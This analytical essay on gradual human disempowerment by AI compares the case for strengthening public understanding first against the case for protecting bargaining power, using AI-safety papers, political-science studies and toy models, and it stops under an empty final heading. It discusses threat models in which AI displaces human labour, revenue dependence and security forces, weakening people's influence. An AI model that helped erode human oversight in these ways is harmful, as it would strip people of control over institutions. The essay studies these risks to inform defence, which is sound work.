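# Collective Epistemic Capacity as the First Point of Intervention Against Human Disempowerment

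## Disempowerment, collective understanding and what "first" means

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. The term dates from 2025 and contrasts with the more familiar scenario in which an AI system suddenly seizes control. Some writers on AI think the first defence against it is people's ability to notice and discuss what is happening. They argue that a public that does not notice its influence shrinking, or cannot work out why, will never back an economic or political remedy, however good it is. Others reply that people can understand their position and still be unable to change it, or that they come to understand it only by organizing to change it. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what it means for one thing to come "first".

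### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people, to the extent that they do. One is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is dependence, since economies need workers, states need taxpayers, and cultures need people to make things and pass them on. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not anyone in charge of it is kind.

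That dependence gives people bargaining power, which is the ability to make a government or firm respond because it needs something they can withhold, such as votes, labour, taxes or obedience. A strike is the clearest example. AI weakens bargaining power by providing another source of labour and thinking. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and so has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Such a state might go on holding elections for a long time, but voters would have less power to make it respond.

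Nobody has to plan any of this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of many local delegations, often rational ones, at every scale from the individual upwards. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written by a co-author of the 2025 paper about a year later, puts the main argument more bluntly, saying that companies and governments do not intrinsically care about anyone, but pursue goals like quarterly profits or national security, and that the best ways of achieving these goals at present use humans. The co-author concedes that the term still causes confusion, because the 2025 paper both introduced a concept and argued that disempowerment could happen and be catastrophic. A reader could find the concept useful but the argument weak.

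The argument depends on feedback loops. For example, an insurance company might replace its claims handlers with AI. The money for their wages now goes to the company and its AI supplier, and the handlers can no longer threaten to walk out. The company has more to spend and a stronger interest in defending the new arrangement, so it spends some of the money on lobbying and advertising. The legislature drops a rule that a human must sign off every refused claim, and customers get used to decisions made by machine. Replacing the next department is now cheaper and less controversial. Rival insurers that kept their staff must follow or lose business, and larger profits fund the next round of lobbying.

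The insurer is invented, but Kulveit and colleagues describe the same sequence from replaced labour to corporate wealth to influence over policy and opinion. They also consider the objection that technological disruption has usually left people better off. They answer that institutions stayed aligned with human interests only because thriving economies, states and cultures needed human participation. Their thesis depends mostly on this inference about incentives. If institutions have also served people for other reasons, such as law, habit or moral conviction, then the loop meets more resistance than they allow for.

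In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the premise more broadly. Jedlička argues that in gradual scenarios technology drives events and feedback only makes matters worse, and that these scenarios omit the public interpretation, organized resistance and open conflict that have redirected earlier technologies. Jedlička still accepts that some paths may end in roughly the kind of disempowerment these scenarios describe.

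Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". Their reasons are mostly about coordinating and hardly about noticing. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies replacing them are increasingly able to influence it. AI may also give states unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to act together. So someone could accept the whole thesis and still doubt that a lack of understanding is the main weakness.

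### Noticing, understanding and communicating

Collective epistemic capacity is a society's ability to notice changes that affect it, understand their causes and communicate this so that people can respond together. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.) *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related idea, humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and maintain a healthy information environment. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Zershaaneh Qureshi defines "epistemics" as the ability to make sense of things, predict what might happen next and react appropriately. But reacting appropriately takes money, votes or other means as well as knowledge, so a definition that includes it assumes an answer to much of what is in dispute. It is clearer to end the definition at communication and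 treat the power to act separately.

A problem in a block of flats can illustrate all three parts. Several residents notice that the water pressure drops every evening. One of them finds that it happens whenever the ground-floor restaurant runs its new dishwashers. She pins a note in the lift, the neighbours compare times, and they take a shared account of the problem to the landlord, who may or may not act on it.

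*What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) gives the example of a lecture in which the professor asks whether there are any questions. Many students are confused, and suppose that each of them could name the step where the explanation went wrong. No one raises a hand, so each concludes that the others have followed and keeps quiet too. The students have noticed the problem and perhaps understood it, but the lecture carries on because they haven't communicated it.

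Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. It is hard to escape because the mistake keeps people silent, and their silence looks like evidence that few of them hold the view.

A group can be stuck in a milder way when its members have no false beliefs about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once somebody says it out loud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which philosophers and game theorists call common knowledge. The announcement changed what the students knew about each other, though it told them nothing new about the instructor.

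A puzzle in the same entry shows how much difference that can make. Some friends have eaten spare ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face, but everyone can see at least one messy one. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring, nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons, "If the other messy diner had seen only clean faces, she would have known the cook meant her and wiped her face at the first ring. She didn't, so she must see a messy face. Everyone else is clean, so it must be mine." At the second ring, both wipe their faces. With *k* messy diners, the same reasoning takes *k* rings. Everyone already knew that at least one person was messy, but the reasoning could not have started without the announcement.

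Real publics do not reason like the diners, and a worried employee has more to lose than a diner does. But the puzzle does show that telling a million people something in front of each other differs from telling them one by one, because only the public telling lets each person count on the others knowing it too. Threshold models of protest, in which each person joins once enough others have, build on a similar dependence on other people.

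Disempowerment is a hard case for all three parts of the capacity. A manager who delegates a shortlist to an AI system notices the time saved, while a translator who gets fewer commissions may blame a bad year. Someone sees each delegation, but no one in particular sees the total, which is why there are proposals for indicators to track it. The causes are spread across markets, politics and culture, so an explanation drawn from one of them will be only partly right. A person who understands what is happening may still not know how many others do.

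Losing this capacity is different from being disempowered. Many people now take gradual disempowerment to mean that humans lose their own skills, especially critical thinking, because they defer to AI so much. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* does not fully accept that concern and doubts that it must end in total disempowerment. Either can happen without the other. A population could stay sharp and well informed while employers and governments no longer needed its labor or taxes. And if the dependence argument is right, badly informed populations have often kept some influence simply because somebody needed their work.

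### Three meanings of "upstream"

People who want to strengthen collective understanding sometimes describe it as "upstream" of other remedies. The word can mean that understanding comes earlier in time, that the other remedies cannot work without it, or that it is the best use of additional effort. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, focuses on the claim about time. Kulveit and colleagues start from societal systems that they consider fairly well aligned with human preferences. The essay objects that "societal cognition" was already declining before people came to depend on AI, and that a weakened public will depend on it faster and more deeply. Its evidence includes a fall in American pupils' progress that began well before the pandemic, and a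 rise in the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The essay grants that literacy is only one indicator of societal cognition. The larger problem is that many things got worse before AI arrived, and the order of events cannot show which of them affect what comes next. The essay ends by suggesting that declining cognition may determine whether the spiral begins at all, which is a much stronger claim that the dates do not support.

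Yang and colleagues come closer to a claim of necessity. They argue that AI can damage collective reasoning through persuasion and manipulation, through cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a tool or another person), and through feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. They add that humanity's ability to handle other risks "may depend" on how resilient its institutions are to this damage. The hedge is sensible. Some dependence is nearly undeniable, since a legislature will not replace lost wage-tax revenue if nobody in it has noticed the loss. But that example requires only a few hundred people to understand one fact about revenue. It does not show that the whole public must first understand gradual disempowerment.

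Rose Hadshar (2026) makes the third claim, about where to spend effort, in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. An epistemic intervention is a tool, programme or institution meant to improve what people know or how they reason. Hadshar calls such interventions "unusually tractable", meaning that work on them is unusually likely to produce results, because people can build the tools without waiting for legislation. She also thinks it is probably unnecessary for everyone to understand their own interests correctly. For example, better investigative tools for journalists could help even if few others used them. She wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately made only the favourable case. It also addresses the concentration of power in few hands, which overlaps with gradual disempowerment but is not the same, since people could lose influence without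 any small group gaining control. Still, her argument suits a claim about effort because it concerns what can be done and how easily. It could succeed even if understanding were neither the earliest condition nor a strictly necessary one.

The reverse is just as possible, as a small example shows. A town has 1,000 eligible voters, and its only polling station is forty miles away. To vote in person, a resident must know the date of the election and be able to get there. Knowing the date comes earlier, since nobody can plan to turn up on the right day without it. Suppose that 950 residents know the date but only 200 can make the journey, and that knowing and travelling are unrelated. About 190 people will vote. A leaflet campaign that tells the other 50 residents the date adds at most 10 votes. A bus with room for 50 people who could not otherwise travel adds about 47.

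Economists would call transport the binding constraint, meaning the missing condition that currently stops an outcome, so that improving other conditions changes little. Knowing the date still comes earlier and is still necessary, but leaflets would be a poor use of the next pound. That would change if the bus cost more than about five times as much as the leaflets, because the leaflets would then produce more votes for the money. There would also be no case for the bus in a town where almost everybody had a car and almost nobody knew the date. The best next step depends on how far each condition is already met and what improving it further would cost, and neither can be worked out from the order of the conditions.

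Yang and colleagues urge action before the capacity to reason together erodes, which is a fair reason to hurry. But the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe also erodes bargaining power, and workers who understand their situation only after their employer has stopped needing them have little left to withhold. Urgency is therefore a reason to work on either collective reasoning or bargaining power, and the priority should be whichever is disappearing faster or would be harder to rebuild.

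The two rival positions reject different parts of the case for understanding. Someone who thinks informed people still lack power can agree that understanding is necessary and comes early, and dispute only whether the next unit of effort should go to it. Those who think understanding grows through organizing reject the claim that it comes first, because they believe people learn what they are up against by trying to change it.

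## The case for strengthening understanding first

The argument for starting with understanding appears in parts across several short works. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Any remedy for gradual disempowerment, such as a tax on AI profits or a rule that humans must make certain decisions, needs people who will enact and defend it.
2. People will not enact or defend a remedy for a problem they do not recognize.
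3. AI is weakening people's ability to recognize the problem.
4. People need that same ability to notice that it is weakening and to repair it, so protecting it now is much easier than rebuilding it later.

Therefore, protecting people's ability to recognize the problem should come first, while it still works.

### Hadshar's case from coups and backsliding

*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* gives the most specific support for the idea that recognition matters politically. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, posted this note on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. It is deliberately one-sided, and she expected others to supply the case against.

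Hadshar expects control of information to matter again because it has played a significant part in past coups and in democratic backsliding, in which leaders dismantle the checks on their own power. She cites Singh, who argues that coups are basically coordination games. An officer who hears that a coup is under way mostly wants to end up on the winning side, which is whichever side the other officers join. If the plotters broadcast that the army has taken over, and enough officers think the others believe it, they will join the coup and soon make the claim true.

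This is good evidence that information matters, but the information is about what officers expect of each other, and none of them needs to understand the public interest. The game also exists only because a coup needs many people. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar expects AI to remove that need, because a small group could do vast amounts of work without much human cooperation. Her note gives reasons to think information will matter more than it used to, such as AI raising the ceiling on how well people can reason, but the interview suggests a reason it could matter less, at least for coups.

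The evidence on the order of democratic backsliding is mixed, as Hadshar acknowledges in footnotes. Boese and colleagues find that freedom of expression and civil society freedoms usually erode first. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *How Democracies Die*, put the capture of courts and law enforcement first, then attacks on the opposition, then changes to the constitution and electoral system. Sato and colleagues also put the separation of powers first, followed by media freedom. Even if the press is usually attacked first, the reason may only be that newspapers are easier to attack than supreme courts.

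Hadshar then asks what would happen if everyone correctly understood their own interests. She takes four routes to backsliding from Riedl and colleagues, and the last column of the table applies her reasoning to each.

| Route | Conditions | Examples | If everyone understood their own interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party captures the legislature | A strong party | India, Turkey, Hungary | Difficult, because the party needs a legislative majority |
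| A president overrides other institutions by popular vote | A populist president | Venezuela | Difficult, because the president needs a majority of voters |
| The executive seizes power | Weak opposition parties and institutions | Tunisia, Brazil | Still possible if the executive can ignore its unpopularity |
| Elites collude | Weak parties and civil society, low state capacity | Indonesia, Guatemala | Still possible against the public interest |

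Hadshar thinks understanding would also help indirectly, because courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. If voters could see that a better-funded Congress was in their interests, Congress would be more likely to vote itself the money. She also considers an executive strong enough to present everyone with a fait accompli, and asks why people would have failed to anticipate this and coordinate against it.

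She allows one exception to the blocked routes, the case where concentrated power really is in the majority's interests. That exception could be large. In the interview, she worries that AI will produce so much wealth that people will sell their political birthright for a share of it. Voters who take that deal may fully understand it.

The argument is also harder to apply to gradual disempowerment. A well-informed public can block changes that require winning a vote, but an insurer can replace its claims handlers with AI without one. The insurer may later need a majority to repeal a rule requiring human approval to refuse a claim. The public could stop the repeal, but the handlers would already be gone.

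### Why she thinks the work is practical

The tools Hadshar has in mind, such as those for checking claims or forecasting events, need no legislation, though she admits that getting people to adopt them is hard. She adds that the success of this work is roughly uncorrelated with that of other interventions. Many of the others depend on governments or AI companies' policies, and could fail together if the political climate turned against them.

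Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a friendly legislature, and two bills each have a 60% chance of passing if it is friendly and no chance otherwise. The chance that at least one passes is 42%. Adding a third such bill raises it only to about 47%. Adding instead a software project that doesn't depend on the legislature and has a 30% chance of success, the same as each bill's overall chance, raises the chance of at least one success to about 59%.

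People can write the software without a friendly legislature, but in Hadshar's account, understanding stops a power grab mostly through elections, courts and Congress. If those institutions have stopped responding to the public, the software could work exactly as intended and change very little. So the work is independent of those institutions while people are building the tools, but much less so when the tools have to affect who holds power.

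### How much people need to recognize

Some remedies need hardly any recognition of gradual disempowerment. A union might support human sign-off on insurance claims purely to save jobs, even if none of its members had heard the term.

Partial recognition can backfire, which is probably the best reason to want more than the minimum. Hadshar suggests in the interview that people worried about their incomes might press for better handouts and ignore political checks and balances. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why that could be dangerous. If the state distributes AI-generated wealth to people who no longer earn wages, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Voters who saw only their economic problem could enthusiastically support this policy, which eases that problem but worsens their political one.

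The political problem would also be easy to miss. Kulveit and colleagues think prosperity could mask people's loss of economic influence. In the milder of their two economic scenarios, the economy grows fast and people remain wealthy in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. So people could fail to recognize what was happening even if they could reason as well as before.

### Whether the ability is eroding

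Evidence that AI is weakening those powers is still thin. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials that found both effects. This is stronger evidence than a survey linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, because a cross-sectional design cannot show which caused which, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes of one such study. But someone can do worse on a task without help and still be able to follow public affairs.

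Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that public understanding could get much worse, or that it could all turn out fine. Forethought also thinks it could go either way. The premise should therefore be that AI might badly weaken people's ability to recognize the problem, not that it is already weakening it. The argument still holds with this premise, but it becomes a case for precaution, and how much precaution is justified depends on how likely the harm is and what preventing it would take.

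Yang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that epistemic decline may make other risks harder to handle too, which is a reason to make fairly large sacrifices to prevent it. A health ministry needs accurate beliefs to deal with a pandemic, and a defence ministry needs them to avoid a war. Damage to a society's shared sources of information could weaken both efforts at once, along with any response to disempowerment. Yang and colleagues also think that manipulation, offloading and feedback loops probably amplify one another. They expect that AI could greatly improve collective reasoning but will not do so by default.

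Their proposed solutions include institutional reform, changes to wider incentives, and better design of AI systems. But reforming institutions takes political support, which was supposed to depend on the understanding that the reforms would protect. Hadshar's privately built tools avoid this circularity, at least while they are being built. Anyone who thinks tools will not be enough has to work on politics and understanding together.

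### When the decline begins

Writers who agree that declining capacity is central disagree about when it starts. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, treats the decline as a result of delegation. In the paper's future scenario, highly capable AI systems help allocate public resources and direct attention towards vivid, short-term crises. Institutions spend their emergency funds on those crises and reassign the analysts who would have worked on slower problems. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive compared with the AI systems, so institutions bypass it. Each time they do, people lose some of the expertise and standing they need to contest the next decision.

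In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions, combined with guaranteed attention for high-impact issues, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. Sahoo argues that this is because the procedures need auditors and experts, whom institutions lose in the same decline. The dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts based on observed institutions, but Sahoo's explanation does not depend on the dates.

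The newcomer to AI safety who wrote the forum essay on preconditions accepts this sequence but places the start of the decline before large-scale delegation to AI. Both accounts could be right, as the newcomer acknowledges, and they partly concern different things. Sahoo writes mainly about the capacity of institutions, while the newcomer relies heavily on the public's schooling and literacy. Either can decline without the other. A government could, for example, keep excellent forecasters while reading scores fall.

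The starting point still affects what a society should do. Suppose its capacity can be scored, the score falls by three points a year, and the society cannot recover once it drops below 40. A society that starts at 100 has 20 years to act, and one that starts at 70 has 10. One that starts at 35 has no capacity left to protect "while it still works" and would have to rebuild it, perhaps with outside help. The newcomer's evidence therefore makes the case for early action more urgent, unless the decline is so bad that the case no longer applies.

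### Whether lost understanding is hard to recover

Forethought argues that good and bad epistemics both reinforce themselves. People with good information and sound ways of reasoning can more easily tell which new sources and tools to trust, so they improve further, while people with bad information find it harder to see what would help. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of improvement. Its example of the opposite is cults that make members move into communal housing and cut off sceptical friends and relatives, who might have changed their minds.

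AI adds its own feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models produced, so errors can carry over from one generation to the next. Early AI products also shape what users expect, which affects which later products can sell.

These examples show that such loops exist, but Forethought picked cases in which they went far. People do leave cults, and plenty of rumours die out. Forethought accepts that some forces correct these loops. Someone who wants to distort public information needs willing accomplices, and heavy distortion provokes opposition. People also adapt by losing trust in bad sources and finding new ways to check claims. Forethought worries that AI weakens these corrections, because automated labour can replace the accomplices while people adapt no faster than before.

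In a toy model, whether damage to public understanding lasts depends on the balance between reinforcement and correction. Let *x* be how far public understanding has fallen below its usual level. Each year, reinforcement adds a fraction *r* of this gap and correction removes a fraction *c*, so next year's gap is (1 + *r* − *c*)*x*. If the gap starts at 10 points, with *r* at 0.10 and *c* at 0.15, it shrinks by 5% a year to about 6 points after a decade. If AI slows correction so that *c* falls to 0.05 while *r* stays the same, the gap instead grows by 5% a year to about 16 points. Forethought gives reasons to expect the balance to shift but measures neither *r* nor *c*.

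Forethought suspects the downward loop may be stronger, though it has not explored this deeply. People could drift into closed AI filter bubbles faster than employers or regulators respond. It also leaves open whether the powerful would lose track of what is true along with everyone else, or would keep good information for themselves and deliberately keep others confused. In the second case, there would be little reason to expect the powerful to correct the problem.

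### Disempowerment spirals

The loop is one case of a more general pattern. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay about how complex systems fail, defines such a spiral as a feedback loop in which an ongoing threat reduces an actor's capacity to respond to it. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it. Similarly, a criminal organisation that intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police faces less resistance with each success, which makes further intimidation and corruption easier.

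A spiral may have a critical threshold, after which the actor cannot recover without outside help. This threshold typically comes well before the actor is wiped out. A cult member may become too isolated and dependent to leave while still having some money and a few friends. This suggests that people could lose the ability to reverse disempowerment while they still held elections and most of them still had jobs, which is a serious reason to act early.

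The essay's argument is a weaker reason to begin with understanding. The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning, coordination and implementation, and a spiral can damage any of them. In the city example, the witnesses know who the criminals are but stay silent because they are afraid, and a better account of organised crime would not protect them. The essay recommends noticing and containing problems early and investing broadly in humanity's capacity to respond. Someone who accepts all of this advice could still reasonably fund witness protection first.

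The essay also considers the objection that humanity may never have been powerful enough to see large threats coming or to coordinate against them. It replies that there would probably still be an early stage when people had the problem under control. This is plausible for a threat that starts small, but less so for one that nobody recognizes until it is large.

### Noticing and still failing to coordinate

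Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment may bring harms people cannot easily recognize in advance, and they want better measurement and forecasting. But they list measurement alongside limits on AI's influence, stronger human control and research on aligning whole societies, and say that a robust response needs progress on all of them. One of their reasons is that countries compete. If some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say.

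Whether better understanding could prevent an AI race depends on the incentives. Suppose two countries each get 4 if both restrain AI and 2 if both race ahead, and a country that restrains itself alone gets 0. If a country that races alone gets 3, each prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to do the same. Making those preferences common knowledge could help a great deal. If a country that races alone gets 5, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 even if they fully understand their situation. They would need an enforceable agreement to restrain AI.

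Public understanding might still change governments' incentives if voters came to value their influence enough to punish a government that raced. This would work only as long as voters still had the power to punish governments.

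## The case that informed people still lack power

Some people doubt that better public understanding would achieve much, because they think people mostly lack the bargaining power to make governments and firms respond. They often cite climate change, where widespread concern has not led to matching action. Some go further and argue that a lack of power is also one reason people fail to notice their situation.

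### How powerlessness affects what people see

The political theorist Steven Lukes described three dimensions of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Suppose a mining company wants the county to keep the tax on its land low. The company might win openly, in a vote on a higher tax. It might keep the question from coming to a vote, perhaps because the officials who set the agenda depend on the company. Or residents might see the low tax as natural, or as necessary for jobs, so nobody asks for a vote. Lukes's former student John Gaventa and his colleagues later called these three dimensions visible, hidden and invisible power.

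In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), Gaventa used Lukes's scheme to study Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area in Kentucky and Tennessee. Outside companies controlled the valley's land and minerals, and its people were very poor. Gaventa asked why they so often stayed quiet when an outsider might expect them to revolt. They had not always been quiet, and the book covers the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933, as well as later local elections and attempts to reform the miners' union.

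His answer, summarized in *Beyond the Prepositions* (2020), is that elites shaped decisions about resources to their own advantage, used their position to keep threatening issues off the agenda, and over time instilled a sense of powerlessness and acceptance. According to *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (2018), people may, at the extreme, defend an unjust status quo.

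This reverses the causal order in the case for understanding, where people see a problem, act on it and so gain influence. In the valley, people with little influence lost when they acted, and after enough defeats they stopped believing they could change their situation. Their children grew up hearing few complaints, so they had less reason to think anything was wrong. If Gaventa is right, a second large employer might raise political awareness in such a place more than pamphlets would, because people could then complain without risking the only job available.

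It is hard to prove that people have accepted their position, because someone who has given up wanting anything better behaves much like someone who is content, or someone who is angry but afraid. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), James Scott argued that Gaventa might have missed resistance that people were hiding from researchers as well as from elites. Scott thought the real puzzle was why subordinate groups so often overestimate their chances. Gaventa calls this one of the most useful critiques of his book, and he has since been impressed by dozens of examples of organizing in the valley that he had overlooked or that began later.

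Scott's objection weakens the claim that powerlessness changes what people perceive. But it supports the simpler claim that informed people can lack power, because residents who knew the companies were exploiting them but kept quiet out of fear did not lack information.

The valley also offers evidence for the opposite order, since learning who owned the land evidently helped people organize. Two of the region's large community organizations grew out of activists' research into how unequal land ownership was. They began as small groups in communities that mining companies tightly controlled, and later spread across Tennessee and Kentucky. Even so, poverty in the valley seems to have deepened over those decades, and the mineral rights appear to have passed from British to American and then to Chinese owners. The decline of mining jobs explains some of that poverty, so organizing may have achieved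 more than the figures suggest.

### Whose preferences US policy follows

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to measure ordinary people's influence across the whole United States, rather than in one valley under corporate control. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that had appeared in national surveys between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people at the 50th income percentile, whom they treated as average citizens, and at the 90th, whom they treated as economic elites. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

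Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, elites and interest groups each predicted what the government did when analyzed separately. The coefficients, which measure the strength of each association, were 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for elites and 0.59 for interest groups. They then put all three into one regression, which estimates how much each matters when the other two stay the same. The coefficient was 0.76 for elites and 0.56 for interest groups, but for average citizens it fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

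They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, and get the policies they want mainly when richer people or organized interests want them too. If so, a campaign to inform average voters could change their opinions completely without changing policy.

It is hard to tell which income group policy follows, mainly because the two groups want nearly the same things. Their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Researchers must therefore rely on the few cases where the groups disagree, and small errors in measuring what each group wants could change the answer.

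Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined those disagreements in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of middle-income people and the rich agreed on 89.6% of the policies. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the rich got their way on 98 (53%) and the middle on 87 (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites.

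However, 67 of the middle's 87 wins came from policies that the rich wanted and did not get. When the middle wanted a change and the rich opposed it, the government adopted it only 26% of the time, compared with 37% when the positions were reversed. The American system makes any change difficult, which protects people who like things as they are. This protection helps less against gradual disempowerment, since remedies such as a tax on AI profits need new laws.

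Other critics question the regression itself. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) generated artificial data in which average citizens had a little over half as much influence as elites. The same kind of regression still estimated the citizens' influence at essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials. Gilens (2016) replied that the high correlation between citizens' and elites' preferences gives no reason to think the original estimates are biased, and that the simulation is flawed.

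*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) criticizes a related method from Gilens's earlier work. Gilens had looked only at policies on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. This restriction focuses the analysis on disagreement, but Enns shows that it can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

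An invented example shows how this could hide the influence of the poor:

| Policies | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The rich like them more than the poor do | 20% | 40% |
| The rich like them more than the poor do | 40% | 50% |
| The poor like them more than the rich do | 60% | 35% |
| The poor like them more than the rich do | 80% | 45% |

Within each kind of policy, 20 points more support among the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But the best-fitting straight line through all four rows is flat, so someone who combined them would conclude that the poor's opinions made no difference.

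To test whether this could explain the real result, Enns simulated policies on which rich and poor had equal influence. Gilens's method gave a coefficient of about zero for the poor (−0.01, against 0.02 in the real data) and a large one for the rich. But correcting for the paradox does not prove that the poor have influence, because the corrected method still showed responsiveness to the poor when Enns simulated a government that ignored them completely. This happens because rich and poor agree so often. Enns concludes that nobody can tell from these data which income group policymakers listen to. Overall public opinion predicts policy at least about as well as the positions of business groups do.

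In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that the rich still seem to rule. Enns agreed that political influence probably rises steeply towards the very top, but the surveys cannot confirm this. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. A study of such families cannot measure the influence of billionaires or of the companies that own AI systems.

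There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that average citizens have no influence. People on low and middle incomes are a majority, and could vote out politicians who ignored them. Bhatti and Erikson, whose argument Enns cites, reason that politicians could ignore this majority and stay in office only if people did not notice or did not care enough to act. If Gilens and Page were right, part of the explanation might be that people do not notice they are being ignored. That would support intervening first on collective epistemic capacity, the position that their result seems to undermine.

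Gilens explains how voters could lack power without being ignorant. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, he distinguishes a group's influence over policy from its agreement with the policies it gets. Middle-income Americans could lack influence without noticing it while they and the rich want similar things. AI could end that agreement, for example if most people still depended on wages while the rich lived mainly on AI profits. Citizens might then discover that they lacked influence just when they needed it.

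So the American evidence does not establish that informed citizens are powerless now. It is unclear how much of their apparent success depends on wanting what richer people want. The case for bargaining power has to depend more on what institutions will need from people in future.

### Voice and teeth

In *Social Accountability: What Does the Evidence Really Say?* (2015), the political scientist Jonathan Fox reviews projects that help citizens hold public services to account. Some mainly give people information, such as how much money a school should have received, in the hope that they will demand better. Fox finds the results mixed at best. He sees more promise in projects that also protect people from reprisals, help them act together, and strengthen the government's ability to respond. He calls that ability "teeth" and argues that citizens need it as well as a voice.

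If patients find that a clinic's nurses are rarely there, they can publish the attendance record and complain to the manager. But if the manager cannot discipline anyone or hire replacements, the clinic will still lack nurses, even if the record is accurate. The same record would be much more useful if an inspector could withhold the manager's bonus.

An experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, which Benjamin Olken published in 2007, illustrates the difference. When officials told villages that government auditors would certainly check their project, up from the usual chance of about 4%, unexplained spending fell by about eight percentage points. Encouraging more villagers to attend the projects' monitoring meetings had little effect on average. The audits brought a threat of punishment that the meetings mostly lacked, though villagers' knowledge is still useful because auditors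 can miss things that residents see every day.

The same would apply to an insurer that used AI to refuse claims. Customers who understood exactly how the system worked might still have to accept a refusal, unless a regulator could fine the company or a court could overturn the decision. Elections are supposed to let voters punish politicians themselves, although trials of voter information campaigns give reason to question how reliably voters do so.

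Fox's argument does not explain where a regulator's enforcement power comes from. A legislature has to create the regulator and pay for its staff, and is more likely to do so if voters demand it. Voters have to notice the problem before they can demand this, which is a fair argument for beginning with understanding. But governments listen to such demands partly because they need things from the people who make them, and AI may reduce that need.

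### Governments that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI revenue with today's "rentier states", which get much of their income from outside sources such as oil sales rather than from taxing their citizens. A government that needs little tax from its people has less reason to bargain with them over how it spends its income. Citizens who pay little tax also tend to be less involved in politics. The government can use its income to keep the loyalty of people who could threaten it, such as generals and wealthy families.

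The comparison supports part of the argument, though the evidence from oil is disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on natural resources did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found large amounts of oil, and remains one. This suggests institutions can survive a large new source of income, but it is a weak test of what AI might do, because Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

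Automated security could also remove a source of bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their police and armies. Those people can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the population it recruits from risks a coup or an uprising that its soldiers will not put down. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both checks. They might also let a government predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it.

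Rentier states still depend on soldiers, whom oil money can pay but not replace. A state with both AI revenue and automated security would need its citizens less than any oil producer does now. Its citizens could understand their position perfectly and still have no taxes to withhold, no way to strike effectively, and no soldiers to persuade. This projection assumes that AI can replace most workers and most of the security forces. Until that happens, citizens keep some bargaining power.

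### Multiplying the steps

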